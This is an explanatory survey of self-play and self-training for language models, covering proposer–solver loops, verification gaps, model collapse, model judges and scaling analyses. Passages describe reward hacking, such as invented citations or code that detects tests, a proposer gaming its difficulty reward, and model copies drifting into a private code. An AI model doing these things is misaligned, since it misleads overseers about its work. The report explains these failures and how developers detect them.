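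Gemma2-2B stopped well before that point. It solved 83.2 per cent of problems within 20 attempts but only 57.6 per cent on one attempt, so it probably had many right answers left to learn from. R1 shows a smaller gap on AIME 2024, with 79.8 per cent on one attempt and 90.0 per cent within 64. Closing such gaps may take better training methods, and improving further requires problems that the model can only just solve.

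Those problems become scarcer as a model improves. Singh and colleagues found the largest gains on problems that the base model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. A model gains little from repeating problems it already solves reliably, and nothing from those it always fails. Progress will therefore slow, even if the training method is sound, unless people or the model can keep supplying harder problems with answers that a verifier can check.

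## Language models that set their own problems

A Go program that plays itself always has an equally strong opponent. For language models, researchers have replaced the opponent with a proposer, a model that writes problems for a solver to attempt. The two usually start as copies of one model, and some systems use a single model with different instructions for each role. RL trains the solver to answer correctly and the proposer to write problems that suit the solver's current ability.

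### Why middling difficulty earns the most

Suppose the solver has a chance p of getting a problem right, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is then p, and RL adjusts the weights according to how far each attempt's reward is from that average. A right answer is 1 − p above it and occurs with probability p. A wrong one is p below it and occurs with probability 1 − p. The average squared distance is

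p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Suppose one model, the proposer, writes problems for another, the solver, and its reward for each problem is p(1 − p), where p is the solver's success rate. The reward is zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails, 0.09 at success rates of 10 and 90 per cent, and highest, at 0.25, when the solver succeeds half the time. The proposer should therefore learn to write problems that the solver gets right about half the time. As the solver improves, the reward for those problems falls, and the proposer has to write harder ones.

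*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more formal argument. It cites a result that the distance between the current solver and an ideal one is at least p(1 − p) divided by a constant, where p is the solver's success rate. This is only a minimum, so a solver that succeeds once in a thousand attempts may still have a great deal to learn from a problem, even though it has very few successes to learn from.

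In practice, developers use variants of this reward. Huang and colleagues use 1 − 2|p − ½|, which also peaks at one half. Another common choice is 1 − p, with no reward if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. This seems to favour nearly impossible problems, but the developer has to estimate p from a few attempts. With n attempts, the proposer's expected reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

The second term is the chance that all the attempts fail. With eight attempts, the expected reward peaks when p is about 26 per cent, so the proposer still does best with problems of moderate difficulty.

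### Four ways to supply the problems

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model writes short Python programs and answers questions about them. Each problem consists of a program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out whichever one is hidden. Running the program gives the right output, so the model can write a problem without knowing its answer. The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

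In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) used real software instead. Their model explores a code repository, works out how to run its tests, inserts a bug, and removes or weakens tests that would reveal it. The solver then receives the original tests as a description of what the code should do. A bug counts only if it makes passing tests fail and every changed file contributes to the failure. If the solver's repair doesn't work, the resulting code becomes a new bug to fix.

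In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had one model play against itself in a negotiation game, noughts and crosses, and a very simple form of poker, with the rules determining who won. They then tested whether playing these games improved the model's reasoning on other tasks.

R-Zero has no outside check. The proposer writes mathematics questions, the solver answers each one ten times, and the most common answer counts as right. The solver trains only on questions where three to seven of the ten answers agree.

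| System | Starting model | Verifier | Tests | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Python | programming and mathematics | 10.2 |
| Software self-play | Code World Model, 32 billion weights, before RL | software tests | SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | 10.4 |
| SPIRAL | Qwen3-4B-Base | rules of the games | eight reasoning tests | 10.5 |
| R-Zero | Qwen3-4B-Base | majority vote | seven mathematics tests | 7.4 |

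The R-Zero figure comes from the paper's main table of results, though its abstract gives a gain of 6.5 points.

### What the gains amount to

Ordinary training achieves gains similar to these. Absolute Zero raised the general version of Qwen2.5-7B from 39.8 to about 46.8, while Alibaba's own instruction-trained version of that model scored 46.7. R-Zero took Qwen3-4B-Base to 49.9 on the mathematics tests, and training on human-labelled problems took it to about 50.6. Matching human data without human-written problems is still an achievement, but neither result shows self-play taking a model beyond what existing training methods could already reach.

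Wei and colleagues have stronger evidence that a model can learn more from its own problems than from human ones. They trained a second copy of their model on the same repositories, using human-written issue descriptions and tests. The self-play model scored higher throughout 150 training steps, even though the benchmark describes its issues in ordinary English and self-play training included no such descriptions.

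SPIRAL's ten-point gain is hard to attribute to new mathematical knowledge, since noughts and crosses involves very little mathematics. Liu and colleagues found that habits such as working through cases and calculating expected values carried over from the games to mathematics. Training on the games probably led the model to apply its existing knowledge more carefully. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, gained only 2.0 points.

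Absolute Zero's gains also depend heavily on the starting model. The 3-, 7- and 14-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5-Coder gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, but Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2. Training the same Llama model on human-written mathematics problems added only 4.5 points. Zhao and colleagues found that answers grew longer during training, so part of the improvement requires more inference compute each time the model is used.

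### Trivial and malformed problems

When Wei and colleagues told their model only to insert bugs, it mostly made one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. The solver learned more after they told the proposer to delete large pieces of code or undo past changes to the repository. Rewarding the proposer based on how difficult its bugs were worked only slightly better than rewarding it for any valid bug. The researchers suspect that a success rate estimated from a few attempts is too noisy to learn much from. The theory behind p(1 − p) may therefore matter less in practice than good instructions and varied material to work with.

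Malformed problems do far more damage. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the output of Python programs it had written, as in Absolute Zero. A filter ran each program twice and kept it only if both runs gave the same output. Accuracy rose from about 14 per cent to between 67 and 71 per cent with the filter, but without it fell below 1 per cent under all four combinations of rewards they tried.

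A reward based on the program's real output didn't prevent the collapse. The proposer filled the training set with programs whose output can change from one run to the next, so no solver could reliably predict it. When the reward was agreement among the solver's own 16 answers, the solver learned to get the maximum reward by giving the same wrong answer every time. With the filter, however, this reward worked nearly as well as one based on the real output.

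Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny invented programming language in which every program has exactly one output. Solvers trained on the real output no longer collapsed without the filter, which supports the explanation that ambiguous programs had caused the collapse in Python. The game of Go also avoids this ambiguity.

In the version that rewarded agreement, admitting only 5 per cent of the programs that failed the check widened the gap between the solver's reward and its real accuracy from 0.16 to 0.44. The solver's test scores held up until the filter admitted far more of these programs, so a developer who watched only those scores would discover the problem late.

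### Why the gains stop

R-Zero improved its models for only a few rounds. Its 4-billion-weight model peaked after three rounds of 15 training steps each and then got sharply worse. A 0.6-billion-weight model peaked after the first round. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which trained on problems with known answers, kept improving for thousands of steps.

Wrong answers in the training data may be part of the reason the models decline, but Huang and colleagues doubt that they are the main cause. The share of R-Zero's majority answers that were right, as judged by GPT-4o, fell from 79 to 63 per cent over the three rounds. The reward contributes to this fall because it steers the proposer towards questions on which the solver's answers are split, and a narrow majority is more likely to be wrong. But in a separate check, the smallest model began to decline when 71 per cent of its training answers were right,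 while the 4-billion-weight model was still improving at 49 per cent.

Lack of variety is another likely cause. R-Zero penalises the proposer for writing questions with similar wording in the same batch. *R-Diverse* (2026) points out that the proposer can avoid this penalty by returning to old questions in later batches, or by writing questions that need the same reasoning but use different words. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that the variety of R-Zero's questions stagnates early, at about the time the solver levels off, and that standard measures of variety miss this.

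Wei and colleagues argue that a sufficiently clever proposer would stop the learning. A Go player can win more only by playing better than its opponent, but a proposer whose reward depends on difficulty has easier ways to earn it. It could set only long multiplications, adding digits whenever the solver improves to keep the success rate where the reward is highest. In software, it could write a test that fails at random, so that nothing the solver learned would affect the result. The researchers therefore advise against training the proposer too far and recommend basing its problems on large amounts of varied, real code.

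*CompassPlay* (2026) changes the proposer's reward. It calculates how training on a proposed problem would change the solver's weights, and rewards the proposer if that change is similar in direction to one that would help the solver with a set of target problems. A reward of p(1 − p) measures only how much the solver might learn from a problem, not whether what it learns is useful.

### A longer run with a guide

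*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran the loop for much longer than earlier studies. It started with DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language in which a program can check every proof. In each round, the solver attempted every theorem eight times. For each theorem still unsolved, the proposer wrote a related but easier one for the solver to practise on.

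A third copy of the model, called the guide, judged whether each practice theorem was relevant and clearly stated. The proposer's reward was its score for difficulty multiplied by the guide's score, so a convoluted theorem earned little even if its difficulty was ideal. Without the guide, the proposer eventually wrote very long theorems, and over 80 per cent of their conclusions strung several claims together with "or", compared with fewer than 10 per cent for the original theorems. The solver could prove more of these practice theorems than of those written with the guide, but they helped it less with the originals.

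However, the guide's measured benefit was fairly small. Extrapolating from their curves, Bailey and colleagues estimate that the solver would eventually prove 67.1 per cent of the theorems with the guide and 65.5 per cent without it, and they treat differences below 1.1 points with caution. Basing the practice theorems on unsolved ones seems to have mattered more. When they removed both the guide and the link to unsolved theorems, self-play did no better than ordinary RL.

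Ordinary RL left 1,346 of the theorems unsolved after 4 million attempts. The full self-play method solved almost 10 per cent of these after 8 million attempts. This is some of the best evidence that a model can extend what it is able to solve by setting its own problems, although the longer run accounts for some of the advantage. The researchers also helped by repeatedly reading the generated theorems, looking for flaws and rewriting the guide's instructions to penalise them.

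### Training on variants of one hard problem

DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes proofs of Olympiad-level mathematics that a program can check, uses RL while working on a hard problem. According to Bailey and colleagues, a fixed Gemini model writes variants of the problem. The prover trains on these variants, and the improved prover can then try the original again.

Suppose a prover has a one in a million chance of proving a theorem on each attempt. It would need about a million attempts for a 63 per cent chance of at least one proof. If training on 100,000 attempts at easier variants raised the chance per attempt to one in a thousand, another thousand attempts at the original theorem would give the same 63 per cent chance. That is about a tenth as many attempts in total, though the weight updates would also take compute.

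This kind of compute counts as both inference and training. The gain is stored in the weights, but the developer pays for the compute to solve one problem. If the developer then discards the new weights, the next hard theorem needs another round of training, so the cost recurs with each problem, as it does with inference. Keeping the weights may also help the model solve later problems.

Bailey and colleagues tested a fixed proposer in their own system. It did better than ordinary RL but worse than a proposer that kept learning, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the fixed proposer tended to write. This disadvantage is smaller for someone who wants to prove only one theorem.

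### Beyond mathematics and code

Training on mathematics questions also raised R-Zero's 4-billion-weight model from 26.3 to 31.2 on three tests of general knowledge and reasoning. So the gains can transfer beyond mathematics, but those tests still have definite answers. Huang and colleagues accept that the method is hard to apply to creative writing or conversation, where correctness is much less clear.

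Researchers have mostly extended the method by finding another outside check. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a proposer and a solver to answer questions using a search engine. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) has a model write optimisation problems together with code that calls a conventional solver, but neither approach offers a way to judge an essay.

Self-play could make a model worse at communicating with people. Wei and colleagues point out that nothing keeps two copies of a model using ordinary English if a private code works better. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that open-ended conversations between copies of a model tend to fall into the same few patterns, whatever the starting topic.

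### How close this is to AlphaGo Zero

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, all these systems begin with models pre-trained on human text, so the "zero" in Absolute Zero and R-Zero means only that they use no human-written training problems. Wei and colleagues compare Absolute Zero to a person who can learn only from a Python interpreter. Such a person, they argue, could master every detail of Python but would never learn what programmers have put into real software. Their own system gets this knowledge from human-written repositories, so it relies even more on human data than Absolute Zero does.

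A language model with random weights couldn't start any of these loops, because it would write gibberish that no verifier would accept as a problem. In Go, by contrast, two players making random legal moves still produce a winner. Bailey and colleagues cite an earlier system that is closer to AlphaGo Zero in this respect, because it builds up mathematics from axioms alone.

Of the four systems from 2025, SPIRAL trains most like AlphaGo Zero, with exact rules and an opponent that improves, but it plays games only to get better at other tasks. Absolute Zero has a reliable verifier but no opponent, and R-Zero has neither. None of the four uses tree search during training.

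### Whether self-play saves compute

Nobody has shown that any of these systems reduces the total compute needed for a given score. They all start from pre-trained models, so at most they could reduce the compute used in the training that follows. So far, they have more clearly reduced the human work of writing problems.

Wei and colleagues come close to a fair comparison of self-play with training on human data. They trained one model each way, both for 150 steps, or about 2.5 billion tokens, and the self-play model reached any given score in fewer steps. But it may have used more compute per step, because it also had to write bugs and run the checks on them. Generating attempts occupied 448 of the 512 GPUs in a standard run, so any extra work of this kind could take a lot of compute.

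Bailey and colleagues compared methods by the number of outputs generated. Their system took fewer than 80 rounds to pass the score at which they expect ordinary RL to level off, so it probably uses less compute than ordinary RL to reach scores near that limit. However, the score counts every theorem the model proved at least once during training, so it doesn't measure how well the model would do on new theorems.

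After 200 rounds and about 1,600 attempts at each theorem, their 7-billion-weight model had solved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 could in four attempts at each. Assuming equally long outputs, the larger model's four attempts would take only about a quarter as much inference compute, even if it used all its weights for every token.

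## Why training on model outputs can stall or do harm

A language model can't learn a new fact about the world from its own outputs alone. If it never learned the date of a treaty, it can guess, but nothing in the guess shows whether it is right. Yet STaR, ReST-EM and R1-Zero all improved models by training them on their own outputs, so the improvement must have come from something other than new facts in the text.

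Much of the improvement came from outside feedback, because people had supplied the right answers used to filter the outputs. A model can also improve without such help if it recognises good answers more reliably than it produces them. It can also reason at length and then learn to give the result directly, which saves computation later but adds no information about the world.

In Go, a program can discover more by computing for longer, because the rules determine everything about the game. A model that reasons for longer about two drugs can work out the consequences of the information it already has, but someone eventually has to test them in a trial.

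### Measuring whether a model can mark its own work

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model's answers improve when a model filters them. Let J(f) be the average score of the answers that model f produces. A verifier g gives each answer a score û_g, and a function w turns that score into a weight. With a simple filter, the weight is 1 if the score passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. The generation-verification gap is

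gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here f[w(û_g)] stands for f's answers after the weighting. When a model marks its own work, f and g are the same model.

In their example, a model gives five answers to a question about a babysitter's pay, and three are right, so J(f) is 60 per cent. The verifier accepts three answers, two of which are right, so accuracy among the accepted answers is 66.7 per cent and the gap is 6.7 percentage points. Filtering helps slightly even though the verifier rejects a right answer and accepts a wrong one.

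If training copies the filtered answers with a loss of ε, the new model scores at least gap − ε higher than the old one. If the gap is zero, the filtered answers are no better than the unfiltered ones, so the model gains nothing from training on them.

Song and colleagues also calculate a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the distance to a perfect score and averages the results. In the babysitter example it is 6.7/40, or about 17 per cent. The relative gap makes it easier to compare strong and weak models, since a model that is right 99 per cent of the time can gain at most one percentage point.

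### Which models and tasks show a gap

On school and competition mathematics, the relative gap grew steadily with pre-training compute when the verifier reasoned before giving a score. The absolute gap showed no such trend. The smallest models had almost no gap or a negative one, so filtering their answers by their own verdicts didn't help.

The gap also depended on the task. The table gives Song and colleagues' results for Alibaba's Qwen-2 models on trivia questions and 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles.

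| Weights | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap, points | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 6.5% | −0.1 | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

The trivia result is what one would expect if a model either has learned a fact or hasn't. The Sudoku result is more surprising because only the largest models could check a finished grid well enough to benefit, even though checking a grid is far easier than filling one in. Song and colleagues suspect that most models' pre-training data included many examples of mathematics being checked, but very little Sudoku.

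A strong model's mistakes are also harder to catch. On school mathematics, filtering by the 72-billion-weight model raised the accuracy of the 0.5-billion-weight model's answers by 21.6 points, but that of its own answers by only 2.3. When the small model filtered the large one's answers, accuracy fell by 3.1 points. So as the generator improves, the verifier must improve too, or filtering will raise accuracy by less.

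In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found that models can be better at checking facts they have only partly learned than at recalling them. The researchers trained eight open models on invented facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to tell true statements from false ones before they could answer questions about the facts, and in most cases this gap closed with more training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 seemed to have partly learned basketball scores from around 2013. It gave the right score half the time, but it accepted 80 per cent of right scores and rejected 88 per cent of wrong ones.

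The disagreement over facts may be due to who supplied the wrong answers. Davidson and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 altered versions of the right scores, while Song and colleagues had models judge their own mistakes. A model with a false belief will tend to write it in an answer and then accept it when judging that answer. Longer reasoning barely changed how often GPT-5.4 recalled these facts, so it couldn't make up for what the model hadn't learned.

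### Why the gap closes after a few rounds

Song and colleagues then trained Qwen-1.5 models in repeated rounds on the models' own filtered answers to school mathematics problems. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for models of 7 to 72 billion weights.

When most of a model's attempts are wrong, even a verifier that rarely accepts wrong answers can let many into the training data. Suppose 2 per cent of the attempts are right, and the verifier accepts every right answer and 1 per cent of the wrong ones. From 10,000 attempts it accepts 200 right answers and 98 wrong ones, so about a third of the training data is wrong. The accepted answers are still far better than the unfiltered attempts, and a model that learned to reproduce them perfectly would go from 2 to 67 per cent correct.

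The result of the second round depends on why the verifier made its mistakes. If it errs at random, it will again accept only 1 per cent of the wrong answers, and more than 99 per cent of the new training data will be right. But it may accept certain wrong answers every time because it makes the same error as the model. In that case the verifier accepts all of the new model's wrong answers, since the model learned them from data the verifier had already accepted. The filter then removes nothing, and the model stays at 67 per cent correct however many rounds follow.

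Real verifiers presumably make both random and persistent errors. Running the verifier several times on each answer removes many of the random errors, but removing the persistent ones requires a different way of checking. Song and colleagues found that different ways of using the same model as a verifier often gave conflicting verdicts. Keeping only the answers that passed every check improved the results for all but the smallest model.

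On harder problems, a larger share of the accepted answers is wrong, so the training data is least reliable where the model has the most room to improve.

Repeated rounds of training also made the models' answers less varied, as RL sometimes does, so the models solved fewer problems when they had many attempts at each. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise some rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones.

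### Model collapse

When models are trained repeatedly on unfiltered model outputs, errors can accumulate from one model to the next. The resulting loss of quality and variety is called model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an early stage, in which models lose rare cases, from a late stage, in which their outputs vary little and hardly resemble the original data.

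The main cause is sampling. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and a model generates 1,000 texts to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. If that happens, the successor won't learn about the disease, and neither will any later model that trains only on its predecessor's texts. Imperfect training and networks too simple to represent the data exactly add further errors in each generation.

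Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training on the real text reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. When they then trained each generation of the model only on text generated by the previous one, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When they kept a random tenth of the original text in every round, it rose only slightly.

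### Adding model outputs to real data

Developers have little reason to throw away their real data after each round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared replacing the data with adding to it. They trained small language models on simple children's stories, had each model generate a new collection of the same size, and trained the next model from scratch. When they replaced the old stories with the new ones, each successive model predicted the original stories less well. When they kept all the stories, later models did as well as the first or better.

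They also showed mathematically why keeping the data helps in a much simpler linear model. The table gives the approximate error as a multiple of the error from fitting the model once.

| Training data in each round | Error after n rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest outputs | n | 100 |
| Only model outputs, but more every round | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n | 5.2 |
| Original data and all outputs so far | at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² | 1.6 |

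The first two totals grow without limit, though the second grows very slowly. The third never passes about 1.65, so the damage stays bounded.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories in this experiment, so a fixed set of good examples protected the later models even though no person had written them. But the largest language model had only 125 million weights, and a set of image models still got slowly worse when the researchers kept all the data.

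A later paper, *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), argues that developers need more real data than earlier work implied, and that adding a small, fixed share in each round isn't enough. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studied the type of model behind many image generators and found that errors kept accumulating when a tenth of the data in each round was fresh.

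This dispute is partly about the meaning of "collapse", which has no agreed definition in the field, as *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) points out. For Gerstgrasser and colleagues, a model avoids collapse if its error stays bounded. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as doing much worse than the model would with the same amount of natural data. A model whose error levelled off well above its starting point could have collapsed under the second definition but not the first.

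Estimates of how quickly collapse happens differ for a similar reason. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse typically appears within a few generations when there is too little fresh data. But *Position* (2025) calculates that, in a simple case where sampling is the only source of error, the number of rounds before total collapse grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. With a billion examples, that is more rounds than anyone will ever run, although rare cases would disappear much sooner.

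Collapse is a bigger problem for people who collect text from the web than for a developer running a self-training loop. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that the known remedies assume that the person using them controls the loop, knows which model produced the text, or has labels for it. A developer training a model on its own answers usually meets at least the first two conditions.

### Larger models trained on their own text

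Critics could reasonably object that this research mostly used tiny models. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) used larger ones, the 7 and 13 billion weight versions of OLMo-2, a family of open models. In each of three rounds, a model generated a billion tokens of text and then continued its pre-training on them. It started each text either from nothing or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document.

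Nakamura and colleagues report a small decline in every condition. The 7-billion-weight model's average on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, and the larger model's fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. The one brief exception came when the larger model started its texts from nothing. Its perplexity improved from 9.6 to 9.3 in the first round, then worsened to 10.2 by the third.

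Selecting texts by perplexity didn't help. The best selection left the smaller model's average at 59.9, where it had started. To check that the training settings weren't to blame, the researchers trained both models on a billion tokens from a curated corpus. This raised the smaller model's average to 60.6 but left the larger one's unchanged, so the check is more convincing for the smaller model.

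Nakamura and colleagues conclude that successful self-improvement probably depends on human-designed methods that bring in outside intelligence. They didn't test any such method, but their experiment shows what happens without useful selection. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to the model, and predictable text can easily be false.

The gains that Costello and colleagues got from self-training also support this explanation. They replaced the whole training set in each round, the setup that leads to collapse, but kept only answers they knew to be right. They also cite Meta's experience with Llama 3.1, where outputs from the 405-billion-weight version improved the two smaller versions, but training the largest on its own unfiltered outputs made it worse.

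### What it costs to check an answer

If self-training works because of good selection, the effort of checking answers limits where developers can use it. A developer who wants 10,000 right answers from a model that is right 2 per cent of the time has to check about 500,000 attempts. The times per check in the table are illustrative, but fields do differ in how long checking takes.

| Field | How to check | Time per check | Time for 500,000 checks | What the check can miss |
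|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | proof checker | 1 second | 6 days on one machine | a formal statement that differs from the intended theorem |
| Code | test suite | 1 minute | about a year on one machine | bugs that no test covers |
| Prose | human reader | 10 minutes | 44 working years | whatever that reader overlooks or happens to dislike |
| Laboratory science | experiment | 1 week | 9,600 years at one bench | effects hidden by noise or a flawed design |
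| Strategy | waiting for the outcome | 1 year | 500,000 years, one at a time | the role of luck |

A developer can run proof checkers on a thousand machines and finish in minutes. Laboratories can also work in parallel, but each one needs staff and materials, and more computing power won't make cells grow faster.

A fast, imperfect verifier can reduce the number of slow checks. If a model accepted all the right proposals and only a tenth of the wrong ones, the laboratory would have to run 59,000 experiments instead of 500,000. Those would still take over 1,100 years on one bench.

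Strategy is harder still because nobody can repeat the same situation with a different plan. A company that enters a market and fails won't know whether another plan would have worked, and a good plan may fail through bad luck. Simulations produce results quickly, but a model trained on them learns what works in the simulation, which may not work in reality.

With prose, it is hard to decide what counts as right. Davidson and colleagues distinguish gaps in factual knowledge and computation from an aesthetic gap, like that of a reader who can recognise great writing but not produce it. Models sometimes prefer a stronger model's outputs to their own, so their judgements may contain a useful signal, but no objective measure shows when those judgements are wrong.

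### Models as judges

When checking answers takes a lot of work, a developer can have a model judge them, perhaps using a rubric that awards points for each criterion met. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, tested how much a model can learn from its own judgments. They used puzzles in which the model has to work out which islanders always tell the truth and which always lie. Every puzzle has one exact solution, so the researchers could compare training on the model's judgments with training on the correct answers.

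| Gemma 3 model | Before training | One round with its own verdicts | One round with real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% |
| 4 billion weights | 31.0% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12 billion weights | 47.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The table shows the best self-judged result for each model. The two larger models did best when the judge explained what was wrong with an answer and the model revised it. The 12-billion-weight model's result nearly matched the result of training on real answers. This suggests that outside feedback may matter less as models improve, at least on short logic puzzles.

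The results were weaker elsewhere. When the 4-billion-weight model trained on easy puzzles and then harder ones, it reached 44.8 per cent with its own verdicts and 53.3 per cent with real answers. Qi and colleagues also trained it on a broader set of questions, including proofs and science questions with no program-checkable answers, but it gained only 1.6 points on competition mathematics. They suspect that it couldn't tell sound reasoning from plausible but unsound reasoning, although the change of training questions could also explain the smaller gain.

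Models acting as judges have biases as well as gaps in their knowledge. When Song and colleagues had models score their own answers from 1 to 10, every model's most common score was 10. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that models favour their own outputs when refining them, and that trying to correct themselves without outside feedback can make their answers worse.

### How training exploits a flawed reward

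RL makes a judge's flaws more serious because it favours the highest-scoring answers, whether or not they deserve their scores. In one common form of RL, the ideal update multiplies each answer's probability by e^(s/β), where s is the answer's score and β controls how closely the new model must stay to the old one.

Suppose a judge gives good answers 8 points and confident, empty answers 10. The model starts by writing one empty answer for every 1,000 good ones. If β is 1, each update multiplies the ratio of empty to good answers by e², or about 7.4. After four updates, the model writes about three empty answers for every good one, and its average score has risen throughout. If β is 4, empty answers don't outnumber good ones until the fourteenth update, but the model also learns everything it should be learning more slowly.

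Better-defined rewards don't rule out reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting flaws in how its outputs are judged. A rubric that gives points for citing evidence can reward an invented citation. A program can pass a test suite by detecting the tests and returning the expected outputs. Outputs that exploit a flaw may be too rare to notice when the developer first tries out the judge, because the model hasn't yet been trained on the judge's scores.

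A developer can look for reward hacking by having people, or a verifier not used in training, grade a sample of the outputs. If the training score keeps rising while the independent grades fall, the developer can stop training and fix the judge. Each fix adds outside feedback to the loop, and in fields like prose and strategy, that feedback usually requires more hours from people who can tell good work from bad.

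## How much of recent progress came from longer reasoning

RL has made language models much better at mathematics and programming, but part of that improvement depends on their longer answers. Researchers have tried to measure how large that part is.

Progress sped up when reasoning models arrived. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't use this kind of reasoning. The 8-point difference can't be credited to longer reasoning alone because, as Epoch AI points out, developers began to use more inference compute, more RL and chains of thought within the same few months. Companies also put most of their effort into reasoning models, so the other models are a poor control group.

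One of the four measures in that second analysis showed no acceleration. It came from WeirdML V2, a programming test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code. Epoch AI suggests that the test's tight limits may be the reason, which would make sense if the recent gains depend on having plenty of inference compute.

### Comparing answers of the same length

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI tried to separate the effect of training from that of longer reasoning. They compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended reasoning. They attributed the newer model's advantage without extended reasoning to training, and any further gain with it to longer reasoning. Each seemed to account for about half of the total gain. But even without extended reasoning, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens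 as the older one, so part of the gain they attributed to training came from longer answers.

Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), corrected for this using the same data. When he plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the logarithm of its answer length, they lay close to a straight line. He could then read off what the newer model would score if its answers were only as long as the older model's. Suppose the older model scores S₀ with answers of L₀ tokens, the line gives the newer model's score S(L) at length L, and its longest answers have L₁ tokens. Then

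gain at equal length = S(L₀) − S₀

gain from longer answers = S(L₁) − S(L₀)

| Test | Gain at equal length, points | Gain from longer answers, points | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice competition) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the longest answers were about 30 times as long as the older model's. Scores rose 28 points over that range, or about 19 points for every tenfold increase in length. At that rate, doubling the length adds nearly 6 points, as much as the whole gain at equal length, so Ho and Berg's comparison could easily have doubled the apparent effect of training.

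Ord had to assume that Anthropic built Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Anthropic had also improved the underlying model, RL would account for even less of the gain at equal length. A straight line also can't be right near 0 or 100 per cent, which matters for the AIME result, but Ord found that S-shaped curves still gave a much smaller gain at equal length. More seriously, he studied only one pair of models, from the first months of reasoning models. He says the important next step is to measure how another tenfold increase in RL would change the line.

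The split also depends on which change we make first. Ord in effect trains the model first and then lengthens its answers, which credits RL training with only 6 of the 34 points gained on MATH level 5. Suppose the older model could also have written 30 times as much, but would have gained only 5 points because its reasoning soon went wrong. Lengthening the answers first would then credit length with 5 points and training with 29, and 23 of the 34 points would require both changes. Ord's charts include the older model at only one length, so we can't use them to work out how much of the gain requires both. If most of it does, RL contributes much more than the 6 points suggest.

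### What more RL is worth

Later that month, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimated how much companies gain by increasing RL further. He began with two OpenAI charts showing how o1's accuracy on AIME rises with RL compute and with inference compute. About 100 times as much inference compute raises accuracy from about 20 to 80 per cent, while the same increase in RL compute raises it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. The line for RL is therefore about half as steep, so Ord concluded that going from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times as much RL compute.

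If both lines stay straight, the rule is

equivalent increase in inference = √(increase in RL compute)

By Ord's estimate, ten times as much RL compute is worth about three times as much inference compute. The estimate is rough. A rise of 33 points over a 100-fold increase in RL compute is 16.5 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, a 60-point rise would take about 4,300 times as much compute. Ord gets 10,000 times because he treats the slope for RL as exactly half the slope for inference.

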